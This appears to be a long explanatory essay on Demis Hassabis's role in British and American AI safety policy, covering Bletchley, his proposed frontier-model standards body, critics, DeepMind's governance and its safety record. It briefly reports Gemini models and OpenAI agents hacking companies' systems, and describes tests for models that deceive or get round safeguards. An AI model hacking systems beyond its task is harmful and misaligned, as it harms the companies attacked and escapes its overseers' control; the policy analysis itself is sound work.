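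Matt Clifford's position was much clearer. Clifford, an investor and co-founder of the start-up programme Entrepreneur First, wrote the action plan that Starmer was launching and joined the prime minister's team in Downing Street to develop it. A minister confirmed that the role was an unpaid direct appointment, in a parliamentary answer collected in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Clifford left at the end of July 2025 for family reasons, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025). The government announced his successor in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. Leung was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models.

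The government published a register of Clifford's interests, along with conditions requiring him to declare his private financial interests. It did much the same for Ian Hogarth, the investor who became the institute's first chair. There appears to be no such register for Hassabis, although his interests were larger. He was running a Google laboratory at the time, and he still runs Isomorphic. The British state has since invested in both Isomorphic and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence.

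Google met ministers and senior officials 46 times in the second half of 2024, more than any other technology company, according to the newsletter Democracy for Sale. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, told the newsletter it was as if the only people with something to say were "the ones with something to sell". The technology department replied that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest. That is a reasonable defence of meeting companies, but it doesn't address Neff's complaint about who else gets heard or explain how the department handles Hassabis's own interests. A register of interests would help, though it wouldn't resolve every conflict. When Clifford later took a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called it "a clear conflict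 of interest".

In public, Hassabis mostly urged Britain to be ambitious. *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (The Star, 2025) reported that he wanted the country at the forefront of AI so that it could influence how the world uses the technology. He also called for international standards on the use of copyrighted material, an issue in which Google has a large financial stake. Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate the most powerful models, but by January 2025 Starmer was saying that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". This suited Google, but there is no evidence that Hassabis talked ministers out of legislating, and weak economic growth gave the government its own reasons to wait.

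### The 2023 warnings and the Bletchley summit

Hassabis probably had more effect on British policy in 2023, when the subject was safety, than in his later role under Labour. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met him, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

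The statement contained no specific policy proposal, and Hassabis was one of hundreds of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. But three heads of leading laboratories had publicly warned that the technology they were building might cause human extinction, which made it hard for ministers to dismiss the risk as science fiction. Hassabis was the only one of the three who ran a British laboratory.

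In June Sunak announced that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. He put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce that would use this access. Hogarth had already warned about a race towards "God-like AI" in an essay published in April, so Hassabis did not need to persuade him. Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black prepared the international summit that Sunak held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies, including DeepMind, agreed that governments should test new models before release. Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

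Hassabis gave this effort a credible warning and his company's cooperation. Sunak supplied the money and the political will, while Hogarth and Clifford did most of the work of setting it up. Something similar would probably have happened if only Altman and Amodei had taken part, though perhaps with less confidence that Britain had the standing to lead it.

The institute's access to DeepMind's models has remained voluntary. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety pledges over a late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). That December, the government and DeepMind announced what Kahn called a major partnership (2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*). Alongside the science projects, DeepMind signed a memorandum with the institute for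 joint research on safety and security, which Isaac and Larter present as an expansion of existing work (2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). A minister later told the House of Lords that the two would exchange more technical information on what frontier models can do and how they affect the world (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

None of this gives the institute any legal rights, so it could not legally insist on testing if Google decided that testing was slowing its releases. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), described the wider agreement as "non-binding". In another answer, in late February 2026, she conceded that many of the commitments were still at an early stage.

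### Hopes for a CERN and a nuclear inspectorate

Hassabis had wanted something much stronger, at least in the long run. A week before Bletchley, he told the Guardian that governments should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and could then build a version of CERN for AI safety research. Eventually, he said, there might be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons.

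CERN pools money and scientists from many countries, so a version for AI would give laboratories a reason to work together. An inspectorate would monitor anyone who stayed outside, because without inspections a careful joint project could lose to a reckless competitor. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that May, so the plan was not Hassabis's alone. The easiest step has more or less happened, since the countries at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report, led by Bengio, but nobody has built the CERN for AI or the inspectorate.

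Political support for the international rules Hassabis wanted then weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a weak joint text. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that rules on AI have "to be international", or countries would compete, but he had no specific plan for achieving this. In London that summer he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation", according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*. He and Amodei argued for shared safety standards in a session at Davos in January 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. The next month, MyJoyOnline reported that the head of the American delegation said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in Delhi that Hassabis attended.

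That answer ruled out an international agency for the time being, which is probably why his next proposal began with an American body and left other countries for later.

### The July 2026 proposal

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it and that society wasn't giving itself the time to get AGI right. He asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

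The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab" and be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff, guard against hackers and fund safety research. At first, developers would voluntarily share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

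Once the tests had proved reliable, they could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would also write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models specifically to pass them. The rules could cover open and closed frontier models from any country, but would exempt start-up and university models below the threshold. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped that other countries would then build shared standards on the American ones.

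The essay proposes putting independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and wanted the body running "before year-end".

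Hassabis made his proposal when there was already some support for government oversight of AI. In June the administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then restricted its GPT-5.6 model at launch to avoid the same treatment. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that Washington was already pressing developers to share models early. Amodei had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* pointed out that a group of researchers outside the companies had published "Plan A", which proposed international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Hassabis contributed a fairly detailed design that the administration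 might accept, and he was someone most sides would listen to.

### Objections to an industry-funded watchdog

TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for urgent action during precious window* doubted that a watchdog could be independent enough to challenge the companies paying for it, or carry much weight outside America. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose view is discussed in the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thought that FINRA was a poor model because the industry could too easily capture it, and that it could not replace government action. The post itself argued that "You need an SEC to your FINRA."

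Hassabis had allowed for some of this by proposing federal oversight, a majority of outside experts on the board and tests that the laboratories hadn't seen. He also had a practical reason for taking the industry's money, since testing frontier models requires expensive computers and people Google would otherwise hire. But the laboratories would help write the first tests, and the essay doesn't specify who would appoint the board or who could remove it. Those details would determine how much difference the independent majority made.

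A compulsory test also favours companies that can afford delays and compliance staff, which Google can afford better than almost any other company. The exemption for smaller developers is a sensible response, but it protects a start-up only until it builds something that competes with Google. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download would be unable to recall a model if the body later found a fault. A foreign laboratory that gave its model away online could reach American users without selling in the American market.

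Other critics thought the plan far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it didn't cover what to do once tests show that a model is dangerous. This is a little unfair, because under the compulsory scheme a model that failed couldn't go on sale. The researchers Eli Tyre and Aaron Scher raised a stronger objection about models that a company never releases. A laboratory could use a dangerous model internally to build an even more capable one, and tests before release would come too late or never happen. Scher also doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, which the essay covers in a single clause. Connor Leahy wanted governments to ban superintelligence altogether.

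Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disagreed and thought existing laws were enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the essay and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. If Clark was right, Hassabis had expressed the industry's shared position more than he had changed it.

### What had come of it by December

Congress had not adopted the plan by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They rely on testing, as Hassabis wanted, but give the authority to the state, which is closer to what Amodei had asked for. A body like the one Hassabis wanted was therefore very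 unlikely to start work by the end of the year, at least through legislation.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act resembles the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan in that it would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is close to the plan's compulsory stage, except that officials would make the decision instead of an industry-funded body. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes well beyond the plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with models that never go on sale, and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, whereas Hassabis had offered only a coordinated slowdown.

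A weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, these measures would not apply before July 2028, only months before the earliest date Hassabis now gives for AGI. His plan could have started sooner because it began with volunteers. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and any of them would need President Trump's signature.

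### Dublin and the call for human control

In Europe he spoke in more general terms. In Dublin in October, Hassabis said governments needed to find the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) echoed his earlier interest in nuclear inspection. The month before the Dublin speech, at a summit in Scotland, King Charles had warned AI executives about existential dangers. According to Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026), Hassabis said there that AGI was a few years away, and nobody made any commitments.

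The British government then took up the subject with more urgency. On 30 November Andy Burnham, by now prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and that people must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20:

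- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier and asked them what governments should do. He told the MPs that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried and thought intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). So Hassabis may well have influenced the timing or the tone. But Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and he mentioned talks with other leaders. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said a committee report two weeks earlier had set out many of the same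 principles. The institute may be the more important link to Hassabis, since he had helped in a small way to bring it about.

Late that evening in London, already 1 December in Beijing, Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement with his support. He wrote that human oversight and continually adapting safety standards were essential to managing AI's risks and realising its potential, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) adds that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. Neither article reported any new commitment from Google. Burnham had suggested to the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would go much further than the access DeepMind gives now. Since August, the decision whether to allow this has belonged to Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai more than to Hassabis.

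## How well the image of a cautious scientist fits his record

The British and American governments listen to Hassabis partly because people see him more as a scientist than as a company executive. In this view, he builds AI to understand the world rather than to make money, shares his discoveries, and is more careful than his rivals.

Hassabis encourages this view. Six weeks after ChatGPT came out, he gave an interview for Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) at a headquarters he called a "cathedral to knowledge". "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, and he compared some competitors to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. In April 2026 he told a London theatre audience that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race (Ahmed, 2026, *Forget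 the chatbot wars*).

Hassabis's reputation as a cautious scientist makes his warnings more credible. When Sam Altman or Elon Musk says that AI is dangerous, listeners can easily suspect a sales pitch or an attack on a competitor. People, even rivals, are more willing to trust Hassabis's motives. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed his proposed standards body, and the safety researchers who thought it was too weak mostly criticised its contents rather than his motives.

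### Mallaby's biography and the case for Hassabis

Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, gives the fullest version of this image. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", a line quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people, but not to Altman.

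Mallaby got this access by telling Hassabis to explain his motives to the public, "because otherwise it won't be accepted", as he recalled to Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. He also called Hassabis "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field", and thought people might accept AI's effects more easily if they got to know him. Hassabis therefore had a good reason to cooperate. The Wire, in a mostly admiring review, found that Mallaby's own admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy".

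However, Hassabis could not change Mallaby's book, though he could comment on the manuscript and had Mallaby talk to his lawyer. He disliked the chapter on his attempts to leave Google, according to the transcript of a public interview with Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. That chapter is probably more reliable evidence than Mallaby's judgements of Hassabis's character.

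There is still a strong case that Hassabis means what he says. As a teenager he went to Cambridge rather than accept more than a million dollars, in today's money, to stay in the games business. He later gave away AlphaFold's predictions. Mallaby says that Hassabis suggested the Bletchley summit to Rishi Sunak and wanted Chinese delegates there. If so, his part in it went beyond his company's cooperation. Hassabis also wants governments to regulate laboratories like his own. In 2025 he told Axios that competition makes AI harder to keep safe, and that the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well" for cooperation.

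Money does not seem to drive him. In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby says he pressed Hassabis on this and concluded that his motives were "scientific curiosity and maybe ego". His ego is considerable. Before their first dinner, Hassabis told Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who saves humanity from aliens, and then said that he identified with the hero. Mallaby calls him the most competitive person he has ever met. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby describes the "classic criticism" that Hassabis is messianic about being the one who brings AI to the world, and that this distorts DeepMind's mission.

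A scientist who doesn't care about money can still want very badly to be first, and that ambition may threaten safety nearly as much as greed does.

### The conditions of the sale and Project Mario

Hassabis's attempts to limit Google's control over DeepMind are the best evidence that his concern about safety is sincere. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to rule out weapons applications and to have an independent committee oversee the deployment of AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Hassabis wanted the committee to have the final say, because a corporate board would be thinking about profit.

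The committee met once, in August 2015. Suleyman warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs would replace the old ones. Mallaby told Mounk that the meeting was a disaster because Musk, who chaired it, was backing OpenAI.

DeepMind then tried to get its safeguards through a change of ownership. The secret talks began in 2015 under the code name Project Mario, and Mallaby reconstructs them partly from leaked internal documents. In an excerpt from the biography in the magazine Colossus, he describes a plan for a partly independent DeepMind whose nine-member board would have had three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members.

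With those numbers, neither side could have won a vote without outside support. Hassabis would have gained a lot of freedom from Google, but he could not have run the company as he pleased. If he had wanted only power, he would hardly have asked for this arrangement.

Hassabis and Suleyman also looked for money elsewhere so they could leave if Google refused. Reid Hoffman, who had attended the 2015 meeting, pledged $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years. But Mallaby puts Google's spending on DeepMind's research in London at nearly $1 billion a year, so Hoffman's money might have lasted about a year. Computing costs were also rising quickly. The threat to leave was therefore weak, and Google presumably knew it.

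Google refused because, according to Mallaby, a profit-making company could not accept outsiders having a say over its technology. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff so the previous month.

Hassabis stayed, and turned from formal safeguards to personal influence. The Wire summarises his new approach as trying to be in the room where people make the decisions, and comments: "It is the best comfort available. It is not much." A board seat for an outsider would have survived a change of chief executive, but his influence depends on his position, and he gave up running the laboratory in August 2026.

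Hassabis seriously tried to put AGI under outside control, at some risk to his relationship with his employer. But after the attempt failed, he kept building AGI for the same company, which had just refused the safeguards he thought necessary.

### Sharing less

The record on openness is worse, and it has declined as DeepMind's work has become more valuable. DeepMind had given away AlphaFold 2's code, but in May 2024 *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without any code, so other scientists couldn't properly check the work or build on it. They could use a web server, but it limited the number of predictions per day and didn't model most potential drugs. More than a thousand people signed a protest letter.

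DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academics could request the trained model, but only for non-commercial use. DeepMind told critics that it had to balance scientists' access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's own drug company. The explanation was candid, but it meant that his company stood to gain from the restriction.

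In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Researchers described more layers of approval and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said he could not imagine the company now publishing the work on transformers that Google researchers released in 2017 and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Google replied that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

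DeepMind's decisions to keep work secret seem to have been driven more by protecting its lead than by worry about misuse. It justified the AlphaFold 3 restrictions by pointing to Isomorphic's business, and the researchers who spoke to the Financial Times mostly blamed competition. A careful laboratory may still have good reasons for some secrecy, because publishing a powerful method helps reckless developers as well as responsible ones. Mallaby thinks that companies should not be allowed to give away the most capable models.

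Hassabis has argued that DeepMind needs commercial success to keep offering tools like AlphaFold for free, according to Fortune. Computing bills do have to be paid, but his argument makes openness depend on Google's finances rather than on principle.

### Patient data

DeepMind's first serious failure of caution involved patient records rather than AGI. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving the company the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients how it would use their records.

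The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had paid too little attention to patients and the public. Suleyman led the health work, so Hassabis shares the blame mainly as chief executive.

DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health work and promised to keep patient data separate from Google. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. Privacy campaigners called this a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that nothing would move without their agreement.

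Too much concern about privacy can also do harm. Barrington, in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, cites another DeepMind system that detected eye diseases that threaten sight. Mallaby reports that it could have saved tens of thousands of British patients a year from blindness but was still not in use seven years after publication, partly because of mistaken worries about privacy. If so, DeepMind's early carelessness may have harmed patients too, by giving people a reason to distrust the later project.

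### Weapons and staff protests

Google banned weapons work in 2018, when its employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The same year, Hassabis signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban, along with a promise not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the post announcing the new principles.

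They argued that global competition for AI had intensified, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security. Google also promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This is a respectable position that many careful people hold, but it is far from the terms on which Hassabis sold his company. According to TBPN Digest, even Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has slipped on the military commitment.

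In May 2024, before the change, about 200 of his staff at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its work with military organisations. They cited reports about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said the contract did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of the London staff were seeking to join a union, partly over the dropped pledge. Alex Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract in 2026.

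Hassabis may not have wanted any of these contracts. Project Mario had shown how little he could impose on Alphabet. But he signed the 2025 post, so he shares the responsibility with Google.

### Late safety reports and middling grades

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to report publicly on the capabilities and risks of its frontier models. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no safety report until about three weeks later, and the first version gave few details. That August, 60 British parliamentarians complained about this in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI.

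Google said it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. It had earlier explained that the March version was "experimental", but people could use that version for real work, so the label did little to reduce the risk. The three-week delay was short and caused no known harm. The lapse still counts against the image of a cautious scientist, because a timely report would have taken Google almost no effort.

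Comparisons with rivals put Google DeepMind near the top of a poor field. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent reviewers gave these overall grades:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Google DeepMind responded that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. The institute campaigns against AGI, so it may well mark everyone harshly, but that wouldn't explain why Google DeepMind came behind its two closest competitors. On this measure, Hassabis's laboratory was still more careful than most of the eight.

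A more worrying incident came to light on 18 September 2026, when Google announced that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed a larger attack by its own agents in July. Google deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, but its precautions had failed in much the same way as OpenAI's.

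Even the caution Hassabis gets most credit for had mixed motives. Google had working chatbots in 2022 and held them back, partly because false answers could damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime", according to the LessWrong *Book review*, although Mallaby has said in interviews that the remark came earlier. Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk at about the same time, and he seems to have meant both the remark and the statement.

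### What the critics disagree about

A reviewer in The Critic suspects that Hassabis is largely a showman, thinks that few serious researchers expect AGI soon, and asks whether he really believes in it. There is good evidence of the showmanship. Colleagues at his games studio called him "the Jedi", and when a demo crashed at the industry's biggest festival, he told such a good story about the game that it got its funding anyway. But the idea that AGI is a sales pitch has become harder to defend since June, given what general models have done in mathematics. Hassabis was also pursuing AGI long before there was any money in it.

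The LessWrong *Book review* takes his ambitions more seriously and criticises him for having two. He wants to surpass Einstein as a scientist and to be Ender, the person at the centre of events when humanity meets a greater intelligence. The reviewer thinks the second is a full-time job and that Hassabis is not focused enough to do it. Selling to Google, for example, spared him the fundraising he hated but gave away control he later spent years trying to recover. This is probably the fairest of the criticisms, since it explains the record without assuming that he is insincere.

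A third *Book review*, on the technology economics blog Digitopoly, focuses less on his character. The reviewer finds it frightening that the preferences of a few people shape decisions about safety, however thoughtful those people are. On this view, a good reputation could even make things worse, because governments that trust the man in charge may put off building proper oversight. Hassabis has asked for oversight himself, so he would presumably agree that it is needed.

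The most personal charge comes from Suleyman, who was dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees, according to The Critic's account of Mallaby's book. The Critic does not say what Hassabis was hiding. Suleyman is an estranged colleague who now competes with him at Microsoft, and The Wire notes that his account of leaving DeepMind differs sharply from Mallaby's. Keeping Project Mario secret would also have required hiding some things from staff, for defensible reasons. David Silver, who remained on good terms with Hassabis, says more kindly that he sincerely hated manipulating people but had so much charisma that it was hard to avoid. That charisma is a reason for some caution in judging his public warnings.

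### Whether slowing down alone would help

Hassabis's main defence is that one laboratory could not make AI safe by slowing down. Mallaby makes the argument for him at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that the world is no safer if one or two laboratories are safe and another eight are not. Hassabis says he sometimes dreams of leaving for a research institute in Princeton. If he did, Google would keep building AGI, perhaps under someone who cared less about the dangers.

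Everyone in the AI race can claim to be cautious. DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on AI safety. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI to be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Musk had been warning about AI for years before he started xAI. Each new laboratory was supposed to make the race safer, but it also added another competitor.

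The argument can be true for each of them and still lead to disaster for all, so Hassabis wants governments or an agreement to slow everyone at once. Whether he is entitled to use the argument therefore depends on how hard he works for that agreement. He has done more than most, with Bletchley and the July 2026 proposal, though he prefers to work behind the scenes. Amodei, by contrast, fought the Pentagon publicly over the use of Anthropic's models. Mallaby doubts that this made the world safer, but the public learned where Anthropic would draw a line.

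The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced by the usual argument that competition with China makes an agreement impossible. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on nuclear weapons when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and that the race between Altman, Musk and Hassabis began for reasons that had little to do with China. By September 2026 the American laboratories had become less divided. Amodei wrote that they had to slow the pace of improvement, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call, according to Millar. In July, Hassabis had already raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

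His defence is also much weaker for smaller decisions. Google could have published the Gemini report on time and kept its weapons pledge without dropping out of the race. A laboratory can take such steps alone, and doing so would make its calls for common rules more convincing.

Hassabis apparently doesn't think he has done well enough either. In an interview in March 2026, Mallaby reported that Hassabis had told him he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. This wording comes from TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, so Hassabis may have put it differently. But the self-criticism fits the epilogue of the biography, as Barrington quotes it, where Hassabis calls the arrival of AI a "mad rush" and hopes the world will "muddle through somehow".
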